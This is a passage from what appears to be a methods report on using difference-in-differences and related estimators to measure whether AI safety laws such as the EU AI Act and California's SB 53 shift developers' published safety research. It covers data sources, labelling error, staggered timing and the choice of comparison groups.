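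Developers' summaries of their policy revisions are unreliable, so anyone measuring those revisions should compare the texts directly. By Zhu's strict standard, developers' accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes, including many for which the account named only the type of commitment affected. Anthropic, for example, moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document without saying so in its account of the revision. A researcher who read only the policy, and not the compliance document, would record those commitments as lost. Zhu also counts such moves as weakenings, but they are rare enough that excluding them doesn't change the 75% figure.

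Language models did Zhu's first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Agreement between the models was good on whether a commitment had weakened and lower on whether the developer had announced the change, so the data on the direction of changes are more reliable than the data on announcements.

### Evaluations

A mandate is more likely to have a visible effect on evaluations than on other research, but the existing datasets mostly omit evaluations. Developers usually report them in model cards or system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Stelling et al. and Zhu exclude these cards, as do the main counts of company papers. Conference papers don't make up for this omission. Of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, 761 concerned interpretability and only 11 concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

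A researcher would have to build this dataset from the cards, recording which risks the developer tested for, how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and whether outsiders took part in the testing. The sensible unit of analysis is the model, because a company that releases six models in a year instead of three will publish more evaluations even if it tests each model no more carefully.

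Reported evaluations also reflect both how much a company tests and how much it discloses. A company may have run the same tests for years and described them only when a law required a transparency report. The cards can help separate the two if they give the dates of the testing, or if they compare the new model with older ones that the company tested when they were new.

### Research papers

The largest counts cover whole conferences. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, before any of the four laws applied.

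*Whose Safety?* uses a deliberately narrow definition of safety and puts most work on reliability and explanation in a separate class. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a broader one. It starts from 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and ends with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mix them. For difference-in-differences, applying the same definition to every developer and year matters more than whether the definition is broad or narrow. A researcher should still try both, because a law aimed at catastrophic risk may have no effect on reliability research.

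Total counts of safety papers at conferences are a poor outcome measure for studying mandates, because most authors work for organisations that no mandate binds. Only about 600 of the 2,328 safety papers had a confirmed link to a tracked safety organisation, company or funder. Over the whole period, Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 of the papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. The totals also omit preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where companies publish much of their safety work.

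The rule researchers use to assign papers to developers can change the counts a lot. For example, Google DeepMind led only 42 of the 107 papers its staff worked on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) splits each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper. This is the best default for a study of mandates. If a law led companies to work more with outside testers, a count of every paper with a company author would rise even if the company's own contribution stayed the same.

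Strauss and colleagues also report the total number of papers, which most counts of company research lack, so safety's share can be calculated. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. After the adjustment for authorship, safety papers made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. In the unadjusted figures, the row for "all generative AI" excludes the safety papers, so they must be added back to get the total. For companies, dividing the 383 safety papers by the 2,157 in that row gives 18%, but adding the 383 to the total first gives the correct share of 15%.

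Their data end before any of the four laws applied, so they can serve only as a baseline. Extending the same method to 2026 and beyond would measure research direction most directly. ETO's *Research Almanac*, from a team at Georgetown University, also tracks companies' overall research output and could be used to check the totals.

The AI Safety Index has the most current count of safety research by individual companies. It covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned models, and excludes model cards and work on hallucinations.

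| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SB 53 applies, or probably applies, to the first five companies in the table. Their average rose from 7.8 publications in 2025 to a yearly rate of 11.0 in early 2026, while the average for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai rose from 0.5 to 0.6. The first group's increase was larger by about 3 publications per company a year, but this may not be a reliable estimate of the law's effect.

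That number is nearly useless as an estimate of the law's effect. The comparison group publishes almost nothing, so we can learn little from it about what the others would have done without the law, and nearly all of the 3 is a before-and-after change. The five companies' combined output also rose from 22 to 39 between 2023 and 2024, when none of the laws applied. That increase is about as large as the one from 39 in 2025 to a yearly rate of 55 in 2026.

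The list also changed compilers at about the time the EU's duties began, on 2 August 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it from there. If the institute searched more or less thoroughly than Stein-Perlman, the difference would look like an effect of the AI Act. A researcher would need to collect the data for both periods again, using one set of rules.

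Counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. Weighting papers by citations partly corrects this, but citations take years to build up, and company papers attract far more of them. In Strauss and colleagues' data, generative AI papers from the companies averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for those from the universities. For recent work, it might be better to have experts rate a sample of papers without knowing who wrote them.

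### The safety of released models

For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

The overall grade would be a poor outcome measure for a study of mandates, because it partly depends on the law itself. One indicator records whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice. The graders also received a summary of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require. The Future of Life Institute told them the summary was context, not a marking scheme, but the state laws were new to this edition and could have changed what the graders looked for.

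Missing answers are another problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that four of the nine companies did not complete the institute's survey: Alibaba, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI. Researchers studying SB 53 would want three of them in their comparison group. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that Mistral AI thinks the method penalises open models.

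The index's "Current Harms" area comes closest to measuring whether released models are safe. It draws on standard tests such as Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark and also covers privacy, safety incidents and military use. A study should use the test scores themselves, since an average of letter grades could hide a large improvement. The institute describes benchmark performance as a floor, because the tests miss harms such as AI-associated psychosis and self-harm.

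Test scores are also only an indirect measure of research direction, because a company can improve them without new research by making its models refuse more requests. They are most useful as a check on the other outcomes. If developers bound by a mandate publish more safety papers for several years but their models do no better than other developers' models on tests of the same risks, the extra papers may have had little value.

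### When the measure moves and the work does not

A mandate can change what a developer publishes without changing what its researchers do. The developer might relabel existing work as safety research, publish work it used to keep private, or withhold work because its lawyers advise it to.

Relabelling is easy because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, no clear boundary separates safety from capabilities research. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. It began as a safety technique and also makes chatbots more useful. If a bound developer starts describing 8 reliability papers a year as safety papers, its safety count rises by 8, its reliability count falls by 8 and its total stays the same. A real shift towards safety could also leave the total unchanged, so distinguishing the two requires examining the content of the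 papers. *Whose Safety?* scores how central safety is to each paper, from a side note to the primary goal. Relabelled papers should score low and resemble their authors' earlier work.

If a law leads a developer to publish work it used to keep private, the safety count and the total both rise. Suppose a developer completes 40 safety projects every year, and a new transparency law leads it to publish 32 of them instead of 20. Its count rises by 12, the same as for bound developers in the invented example, even though it does no more research than before. The data would show a jump soon after the law and then a return to the old rate of growth. Many of the new papers would describe experiments on old models, and the number of people writing safety papers might hardly change. The law would still benefit outsiders, who could now read the papers.

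It is unclear how much safety research companies keep private. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites limited anecdotal evidence from current and former employees that some work stays unpublished, partly because of concerns about publicity, and that some is published only after a long embargo. Delaney and colleagues add that some work goes unpublished because writing a paper takes effort. Published work can also go uncounted. Anthropic puts many safety posts only on its separate alignment site, so a count based on the company's main research page would miss them.

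If developers withhold safety research for legal reasons, a successful law would look like a failure. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, and a paper showing that a model deceived its testers might help a regulator prove a violation. Strauss and colleagues similarly argue that companies have reason to keep records of how people use deployed models private, because the records could reveal legal liabilities. A sign of withholding would be that developers bound by the law publish fewer papers on dangerous capabilities and incidents, while their work on less incriminating subjects such as interpretability continues and their safety teams stay the same size.

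Commercial secrecy can also reduce publishing, so a study has to distinguish it from legal caution. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published generative AI research declined broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, before any of the four laws applied. Secrecy should affect capabilities papers most, and developers not bound by the laws have the same motive to keep their work secret. Legal caution should mainly affect safety papers at bound developers.

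If a law leads a developer to do more safety research but publish a smaller fraction of it, the number of published safety papers may not change. Researchers who find no effect on papers should therefore report only that they found no effect on published research, unless they also have evidence on staff or computing power.

### Errors in machine labelling

Most of these datasets rely on a language model to decide which papers are about safety. Its mistakes do little harm to difference-in-differences if they are equally common among bound and unbound developers, both before and after the law. Let $a$ be the fraction of true safety papers that the model labels as safety, and $b$ the fraction of other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. A developer with $S$ safety papers and $C$ others then has a measured count of

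$$aS + bC.$$

In the invented example, the difference-in-differences is 8 for safety papers and 72 for all other papers. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.01$, the estimate is $0.9 \times 8 + 0.01 \times 72 \approx 7.9$, close to the true value of 8.

Now suppose that after the law, bound developers start using the statute's vocabulary in their abstracts, so the model detects all of their safety papers instead of 90%. If nothing else changes, the estimate rises to about 11.1 papers a year, 3 of which come only from the change in wording.

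*Whose Safety?* ran a second language model on samples of its papers to check the first. The two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper, and on 85% of second-stage decisions about whether safety or ethics was a central enough concern. Where they disagreed at the second stage, a human reader sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. These are decent results for tracking the whole field, but a study of a mandate has to establish whether the error rate changed at bound developers after the law, and overall accuracy figures can't show that.

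The remedy is to have people label a sample of papers from each of the four groups (bound and unbound, before and after) without knowing which developer wrote a paper or when. They should read the methods and results as well as the abstract, because the abstract is the easiest part to reword. The researcher can then estimate $a$ and $b$ for each group and correct the counts. The same model should also classify papers from every year with the same instructions, since switching to a newer model partway through could itself create a jump in the counts.

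## Setting up the comparison and the estimating equation

Four averages were enough for the invented example, but a real study will follow each developer over several years. Researchers usually fit such data with a regression:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

- $Y_{i,t}$ is the safety output of developer $i$ in period $t$, such as its number of safety papers.
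- $\alpha_i$ is the developer effect, a separate constant for each developer. It absorbs anything that keeps one developer's output above another's throughout the study, such as its founders' interests.
- $\lambda_t$ is the period effect, a separate constant for each period. It absorbs anything that changes every developer's output by the same amount, such as a new safety conference.
- $D_{i,t}$ is 1 if the mandate binds developer $i$ in period $t$, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the $D_i$ used earlier, it switches on only when the mandate starts.
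- $\beta$ is the estimated effect of the mandate.
- $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is everything else, such as a merger or the departure of a research team. If such events raise output at bound developers just after the law starts, $\beta$ will wrongly include them.

With two periods and one start date, this regression gives exactly the same answer as subtracting the unbound group's change from the bound group's. Baker and colleagues show why by building each average from four parts. In the example, unbound developers average 10 papers before the law. Being in the bound group adds 10, the later period adds 4, and being in the bound group in the later period adds another $\beta = 8$. The average therefore rises from 10 to 14 papers for unbound developers and from 20 to 32 for bound ones. Giving each developer its own constant instead of one per group doesn't change $\beta$, provided every developer appears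 in both periods.

A study that weights companies by their research staff should fix the weights at staff numbers from before the law. If the weights change from year to year, the regression no longer matches the simple subtraction, and hiring could change the estimate even if no company's output changed.

### Papers or percentages

As noted earlier, switching from papers to percentages halves the estimate in the example.

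| Assumption about growth without the law | Bound developers without the law | Bound developers with the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups add the same number of papers | 20 + 4 = 24 | 32 | 8 papers, or 33% |
| Both groups grow by the same percentage | 20 × 1.4 = 28 | 32 | 4 papers, or 14% |

It would be convenient if parallel trends held on both scales, but that rarely happens. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, considered every way of rescaling an outcome that preserves its order, including taking logarithms. They proved that parallel trends holds on all of these scales in essentially three cases:

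- the law binds developers as if at random;
- the spread of output across developers would have stayed the same over time without the law;
- some developers fit the first description and all the others fit the second.

AI mandates don't fit the first two cases, because they target the largest developers and safety research is growing quickly. The third fits a little better, since some developers have stable output because they publish no safety research year after year. But it also requires that the mandates bind growing developers as if at random, and compute thresholds are far from random.

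Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test that can rule out parallel trends on every scale. Suppose 50% of unbound developers published no safety papers before the law and 20% published none after it, a fall of 30 percentage points. If only 10% of bound developers published none before the law, the same fall would leave −20% of them publishing none, which is impossible. Parallel trends then can't hold on every scale, so the researcher has to defend a particular one. Passing the test is only weak evidence that parallel trends hold on every scale, especially with so few developers.

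The best way to defend the choice of scale is to explain why output grows. If each company spends a fixed fraction of a growing budget on safety, percentages are the natural scale. If growth comes from something like a new workshop to which every company sends two papers, the number of papers is better. Data from before the law can also help. Suppose unbound developers averaged 5, 7 and 10 papers in the three years before the law, and bound developers averaged 10, 14 and 20. The gap widened from 5 papers to 10, but bound developers published twice as much every year, which favours percentages.

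Percentages seem the better default for AI developers, because developers differ so much in size and their budgets tend to grow in proportion to it. A study should still report results in both percentages and absolute amounts. If the law appears to work on only one of these scales, the evidence that it works is weak.

### Logarithms, zeros and Poisson regression

The usual way to work in percentages is to replace $Y_{i,t}$ with its logarithm, but zero has no logarithm, and several developers in the AI Safety Index's count have no safety publications in any period. Many researchers use $\log(1+Y)$ instead and read the result as a percentage.

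*Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that this reading is wrong. If a law moves some developers from zero to a positive number, a researcher can get an effect of any size by changing the units. Suppose one developer goes from 0 papers to 2 and another from 20 to 32, and every paper has ten pages.

| Change in $\log(1+Y)$ | Counting papers | Counting pages |
|---|---|---|
| Developer going from 0 papers to 2 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
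| Developer going from 20 papers to 32 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Counting pages instead of papers nearly triples the first developer's apparent response, though its research is the same. Chen and Roth found the same sensitivity to units when they re-ran ten studies from the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation. In five of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than its original size.

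For counts of papers, they suggest Poisson regression, which applies the developer and period effects to the average itself:

$$E[Y_{i,t}] = \exp(\alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{i,t}).$$

Here $\exp(\beta) - 1$ is the percentage effect. In the example, bound developers' output rose by a factor of 1.6 and unbound developers' by a factor of 1.4, so $\exp(\beta) = 1.6/1.4 \approx 1.14$, which gives the 14% in the table above. The calculation requires parallel trends in percentages, and it works when some counts are zero. Despite the name, the counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution.

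The result is the percentage change in the group's average output, not the average of each developer's percentage change, so the largest publishers dominate it. That is reasonable when the question is how much safety research the law produced. The result also treats a move from 0 papers to 1 like a move from 1 to 2. Chen and Roth think this is sensible when a developer has zero papers only because of publication timing. But a company that has never published safety research may have chosen not to, so a study should report separately whether the law increased the fraction of developers that publish any safety research.

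Poisson regression still needs a comparison group with some published papers. A developer with zero papers in every period has no growth rate, so it adds no information about what growth would have been without the law. Of the four comparison developers in the AI Safety Index data (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Z.ai), only Alibaba has any papers, so it is the only one left in the comparison group.

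### Exposure as a matter of degree

Some developers have more to lose from a law than others. A researcher can capture this by replacing the yes-or-no variable with a score $S_i$:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\, S_i \times \text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$

where $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 once the law applies and 0 before.

For the EU's AI Act, one possible measure of exposure is the share of a developer's revenue that comes from the EU. The researcher should measure this share before the law, so that a company's response to the law can't change its score. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) did this for the EU's privacy law, which was enforced from 2018, using sales patterns from 2010.

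EU revenue share measures a developer's incentive to comply, not its legal duties. A company that earns 5% of its revenue in the EU has the same Article 55 duties as one that earns 40%, but would lose less if the Commission restricted its access to the market. The share is also an imperfect measure of incentive, because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. Few developers publish their EU revenue, so the score would often be an estimate.

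Another candidate is how far a developer's largest model exceeds the compute threshold:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ \log_{10}\frac{C_i}{10^{25}}\right).$$

If exposure is the base-10 logarithm of a developer's largest training run divided by the $10^{25}$-operation threshold, a developer whose largest model used $10^{26}$ operations scores 1, and one at $3 \times 10^{25}$ scores about 0.48. This is a poor measure of exposure because the duties don't increase with distance from the threshold. A developer just above it scores almost zero but has every duty. Distance is more useful for deciding how confident to be that the duties apply to a developer at all. For California's transparency reports, which apply to individual models, the fraction of a developer's releases above $10^{26}$ operations would be a better score.

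Using degrees of exposure also requires a stronger assumption than ordinary parallel trends. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that, if some developers have no exposure, ordinary parallel trends is enough to estimate what a given level of exposure did to the developers that had it, compared with none. Estimating what more exposure would do requires the stronger assumption.

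Suppose safety output rises by 4 papers at developers with no EU revenue, by 7 at those with a 10% share and by 16 at those with a 30% share. Subtracting the 4 gives effects of 3 and 12 papers. It is tempting to conclude that tripling a developer's exposure adds 9 papers. But perhaps the developers with a 30% share have large compliance departments, and would have added 9 papers even with a 10% share. Write $\tau(d \mid g)$ for the effect that exposure $d$ would have on developers whose actual exposure is $g$. Then

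$$\underbrace{\tau(30 \mid 30) - \tau(10 \mid 10)}_{12-3\,=\,9} = \underbrace{\tau(30 \mid 30) - \tau(10 \mid 30)}_{12-9\,=\,3} + \underbrace{\tau(10 \mid 30) - \tau(10 \mid 10)}_{9-3\,=\,6}.$$

Only 3 of the 9 papers result from greater exposure. The other 6 result from the two groups responding differently to the same law, which Callaway and colleagues call selection bias.

To remove this bias, they introduce an assumption called strong parallel trends. At each level of exposure, the average change in outcomes among developers with that exposure must equal the average change that all developers would show if they had it. This means developers with high and low EU revenue shouldn't differ systematically in how they would respond to the same exposure. Data from before the law can't test this, because no developer was exposed yet.

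The strong parallel trends assumption is doubtful for AI developers, because those that sell most in the EU are probably also the most used to European regulation. If every developer in the study has some exposure, the assumption is unavoidable, because more exposed developers can only be compared with less exposed ones. If some developers have no exposure, it is safer to compare two or three bands of exposure with the unexposed group and report each effect separately. Separate effects can also show whether the response levels off as exposure rises, which a single regression line would hide.

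### When developers become bound at different times

Developers can come under the same law in different years. The EU's systemic-risk duties, for example, apply to a developer only once it has a model above the threshold. The ordinary regression can give badly wrong estimates when timing varies in this way.

In a hypothetical example, a law binds an early group of developers from 2026 and a late group of the same size from 2027. The law's effect starts small and grows, as is likely when research takes years to plan and publish. The figures are average numbers of safety papers per developer.

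| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 20 | 24 | 34 |
| Early group without the law | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Late group | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late group without the law | 10 | 12 | 14 |

In the early group, the law adds 2 papers in the first year and 10 in the second. In the late group, it adds 2. These effects are all positive and average 4.7. Parallel trends holds exactly, since both groups would have added 2 papers a year without the law, yet the ordinary regression gives $\beta = -2$.

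Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, explains how this happens. The regression's estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. Here there are two, with equal weights:

- From 2025 to 2026, the early group becomes bound and the late group serves as the control. The estimate is $(24-20) - (12-10) = 2$, which is correct.
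- From 2026 to 2027, the late group becomes bound and the early group serves as the control, even though it is already bound. The estimate is $(16-12) - (34-24) = -6$.

The average of 2 and −6 is −2. The second comparison fails because the early group gained 10 papers in 2027, and 8 of those came from the law's growing effect. The regression treats all 10 as the ordinary trend and subtracts them. If the law's effect had stayed constant after its first year, the early group would have been a valid control.

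Adding developers that the law never binds helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third group of the same size publishes 5, 7 and 9 papers. The regression now gives 2, which has the right sign but is less than half the true average. It gives no weight to the early group's second year, when the effect was largest. Event-study plots from ordinary regressions can have a similar problem, because the estimate for one year can include effects from other years.

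### The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator

In 2021 Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published an estimator that never uses a bound developer as a control. It has four steps:

1. Group the developers by the period $g$ in which the law first binds them. Leave out any that were already bound when the data start, since they have no "before".
2. For each group and each later period $t$, choose controls that the law has not yet bound by $t$. They can include developers it never binds.
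3. Subtract the controls' change since period $g-1$ from the group's change over the same span:

$$\hat\tau(g,t) = (\bar Y_{g,t} - \bar Y_{g,g-1}) - (\bar Y_{\text{controls},t} - \bar Y_{\text{controls},g-1}).$$

4. Average the results in whatever way answers the question, such as over all bound developers and periods, or by the number of years since the law bound them.

With the never-bound group as the control, the estimates are all correct:

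| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early group | (24 − 20) − (7 − 5) = 2 | (34 − 20) − (9 − 5) = 10 |
| Late group | Not yet bound | (16 − 12) − (9 − 7) = 2 |

The estimated effects average 4.7 papers. The effect is 2 papers in the first year under the law and 10 in the second, which is more informative than the average alone. Without the never-bound group, the method could estimate only the 2026 effect, because no valid controls would remain in 2027, a limit of the data that the ordinary regression does not show.

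An alternative called imputation estimates the developer and period effects using only observations of developers that are not yet bound or never bound. It uses these effects to predict what each bound developer would have produced without the law, then averages the differences between actual and predicted output. In this example it also gives 4.7.

Researchers disagree about how often the choice of method matters. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. Switching from the ordinary regression to the Callaway and Sant'Anna approach changed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to imputation changed it in 12.0%. Many of these changes could be noise, and after allowing for noise, Hull put the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at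 no more than 2.4%. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors that were on average 40% larger for the Callaway and Sant'Anna approach and 9% larger for imputation.

Hull's results are reassuring for economics, but probably less so for a study of AI developers. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same test to 40 business papers and found more frequent sign changes, in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. The disagreements were concentrated in studies where companies entered and left the data and in studies without a never-bound group. AI research has many new companies, and few large developers are clearly outside every mandate.

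Imputation is probably the best main method here, because a study with so few developers needs to preserve precision. The ordinary regression is worth reporting too. If their estimates differ, the researcher should find out which comparisons cause the gap.

### Several laws on one developer

The regression can include a separate term for each law:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta_{EU} EU_{i,t} + \beta_{CA} CA_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$

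where $EU_{i,t}$ and $CA_{i,t}$ are 1 when the EU's systemic-risk duties and California's SB 53 apply. This form assumes that each law adds the same amount to every developer's output, whatever other laws apply. Overlapping duties make that unlikely. A company that has already written a safety framework for Brussels needs less new work to satisfy California.

The data can't support an extra term for being subject to both the EU's and California's laws. Every developer that California binds appears to have the EU duties too, so that term would be identical to the term for California. The coefficient $\beta_{CA}$ therefore measures the effect of adding SB 53 to the EU's rules. Until Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, the terms for New York's and Illinois's laws would also be identical to each other, so a study can estimate only the two laws' combined effect.

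For treatments that switch on and off, *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) suggests a clearer approach, which is to group units by the whole sequence of treatments they receive. This also suits overlapping laws. AI developers could be grouped into those with neither the EU's nor California's duties, those with the EU's only, and those with the EU's followed by California's. The last two groups each have their own effect, measured against the first.

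Suppose safety output rises by 1 paper in the group subject to neither law, by 3 in the EU-only group and by 8 in the group subject to both. The EU duties then added 2 papers in the EU-only group, and the two laws together added 7 in the group subject to both. Attributing the remaining 5 to California's law assumes that the EU duties alone would also have added 2 papers in that group.

This assumption is questionable because the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic did more safety work in response than Mistral AI or Alibaba did, the estimated effect of California's SB 53 would include an effect of the EU's law. Comparing the groups only up to July 2026 would avoid the change in enforcement, but it would leave just seven months for SB 53 to affect research.

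The main drawback of grouping by sequence is that, with thirteen developers and four laws, some groups would contain only one company. It may be better to estimate the combined effect of all the laws than to estimate each law's effect from one or two companies. Counting how many laws bind each developer is a poor substitute, because it assumes that a fourth law adds as much as the first.

### Comparing safety with capabilities inside each developer

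A study can estimate a mandate's effect on research direction by comparing each developer's safety papers with its own capabilities papers, which removes the effect of overall growth in its research. Researchers call this a triple difference because it compares safety with capabilities papers, developers bound by the mandate with those that are not, and the period before the mandate with the period after.

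Each developer now has two counts in each period, one for each topic $k$. The regression is

$$\log Y_{i,k,t} = \alpha_{i,k} + \lambda_{k,t} + \mu_{i,t} + \beta D_{i,t}\, s_k + \varepsilon_{i,k,t},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 for safety papers and 0 for capabilities papers. The term $\alpha_{i,k}$ absorbs each developer's usual output on each topic, and $\lambda_{k,t}$ absorbs growth in each topic across the whole field. The new term, $\mu_{i,t}$, absorbs anything that changes both of a developer's counts by the same percentage in a given period, such as a larger budget.

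Subtracting the capabilities equation from the safety equation removes $\mu_{i,t}$:

$$\log\frac{Y_{i,S,t}}{Y_{i,C,t}} = (\alpha_{i,S} - \alpha_{i,C}) + (\lambda_{S,t} - \lambda_{C,t}) + \beta D_{i,t} + (\varepsilon_{i,S,t} - \varepsilon_{i,C,t}).$$

The first bracket is a constant for each developer and the second is a constant for each period, so the equation is an ordinary difference-in-differences. Its outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of safety papers to capabilities papers, so it estimates a change in research direction.

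In the earlier case, bound developers' safety papers rose from 20 to 32 and their total from 200 to 320. If all their other papers count as capabilities research, the ratio of safety to capabilities papers was 20 to 180 before the law and 32 to 288 after it, or 0.11 both times. The ratio at unbound developers was also 0.11 in both periods, so the estimated effect on direction is zero. If bound developers' total had risen only to 256, their ratio after the law would have been 32 to 224, or 0.14, a rise of 29%.

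Using paper counts instead of their logarithms would give a misleading answer. In the case where the direction of research didn't change, the difference-in-differences is 8 for safety papers and 72 for capabilities papers. Subtracting the second from the first gives −64, which wrongly suggests that the law turned research sharply away from safety. The result is negative only because developers publish many more capabilities papers to begin with.

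Baker and colleagues warn that a triple difference isn't always one difference-in-differences minus another, particularly when groups become bound at different times. The researcher can avoid this problem here by applying the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator to the logarithm of each developer's ratio. If some counts are zero, the researcher can use a Poisson regression with the same three sets of effects instead of taking logarithms.

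Readers will misinterpret the triple difference if they take a higher ratio of safety papers to other papers to mean more safety research. Suppose bound developers would have published 28 safety papers and 252 others without the law. If the law's paperwork took time only from capabilities researchers, and the number of other papers fell to 200, the ratio would rise by 26% with no additional safety papers. The direction of research would have changed, but a legislator who wanted more safety research would not have gotten any. This is another reason to report the separate counts alongside the ratio.

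The ratio is also more sensitive to relabelling than a simple count, because each relabelled paper raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. If bound developers relabelled 8 of their 288 other papers as safety research, the ratio would rise from 32/288 to 40/280. This 29% increase is as large as the real shift above. Secrecy about capabilities research remains a problem because $\mu_{i,t}$ removes only a slowdown in publishing that affects both topics equally.

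The triple difference also assumes a form of parallel trends, namely that without the law the ratio would have changed by the same percentage at bound and unbound developers. The assumption can hold if bound developers grow faster overall, but not if their priorities change relative to those of unbound developers for reasons other than the law. For example, competition to release products could push the largest companies towards capabilities research without changing a nonprofit institute's priorities. The ratio would then fall at bound developers relative to unbound ones, and the estimate would understate how much the law shifted research towards safety.

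## Finding comparable developers when the bound ones are the largest

AI laws bind the companies with the most computing power and revenue, which makes the parallel-trends assumption doubtful. A study therefore needs unbound developers whose safety research would probably have grown at a similar rate to the bound companies' if the laws had not passed.

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, showed which ways of selecting who is bound by a policy are compatible with parallel trends. If a trait such as computing power determines who is bound, and we assume nothing more, average growth without the law must be unrelated to that trait. Developers with enormous training runs would, on average, have to add as many safety papers without the law as developers with small ones. That is hard to believe, since a company that can afford ever larger training runs can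 also afford more safety researchers.

Ghanem and colleagues also show that the bias can depend on how far apart the groups start. Suppose the gap between bound and unbound developers would have grown by a fraction $k$ without the law. Then

$$\text{bias} = k \times \text{gap before the law}.$$

In the invented example, the gap was 10 papers, so growth of 40% in both groups gives a $k$ of 0.4 and a bias of 4 papers. The same $k$ would give a bias of 0.8 papers if the comparison group had started 2 papers behind. Nobody knows $k$, so it is safer to compare developers that started close together.

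Adjusting for other differences can also help. Ghanem and colleagues re-analysed an American job-training programme for which an experiment had given a reliable estimate of the effect. Plain difference-in-differences gave a badly wrong estimate, and adjusting for participants' characteristics reduced the error. A study of AI developers could adjust for revenue or staff numbers before the law, but with thirteen developers it could include one or two such variables at most.

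### Candidate comparison groups

Developers just under a threshold are the most natural comparison because they sell similar products and hire from the same pool as the bound developers. For SB 53, the best candidates are developers whose largest model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with revenue under $500 million, if any exist, are another option, but comparing them with large developers would isolate only the effect of the extra duties on large developers. Both groups are imperfect because a developer can be just under a threshold because it is catching up or because it is falling behind, and its safety research could be heading either way. A developer about to cross the threshold may also start preparing early.

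Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek train large general-purpose models and compete on the same benchmarks. They publish too little safety research for a useful comparison of paper counts. Chinese regulation and American controls on chip exports also affect their work. These developers are more useful for comparing outcomes that exist for every released model, such as scores on safety tests.

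Universities are a possible comparison group because they publish plenty of safety research and the mandates bind few if any of them. Strauss and colleagues' dataset covers both companies and universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. Universities follow the same research trends as companies, but they have no products to protect and their budgets don't depend on AI revenue. Newcomers may also be making safety research grow faster at universities. At three leading machine-learning conferences, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a known safety organisation, company or funder behind them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. If university safety research would have grown faster than company research even without a law, comparing the two understates the law's effect.

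Downstream firms, which build products on other companies' models, are numerous and face similar commercial pressures. But most do no research on how to make frontier models safe, so their paper counts would be zero before and after the law. They could still be a comparison group for a narrower outcome, such as how carefully companies test AI products before release.

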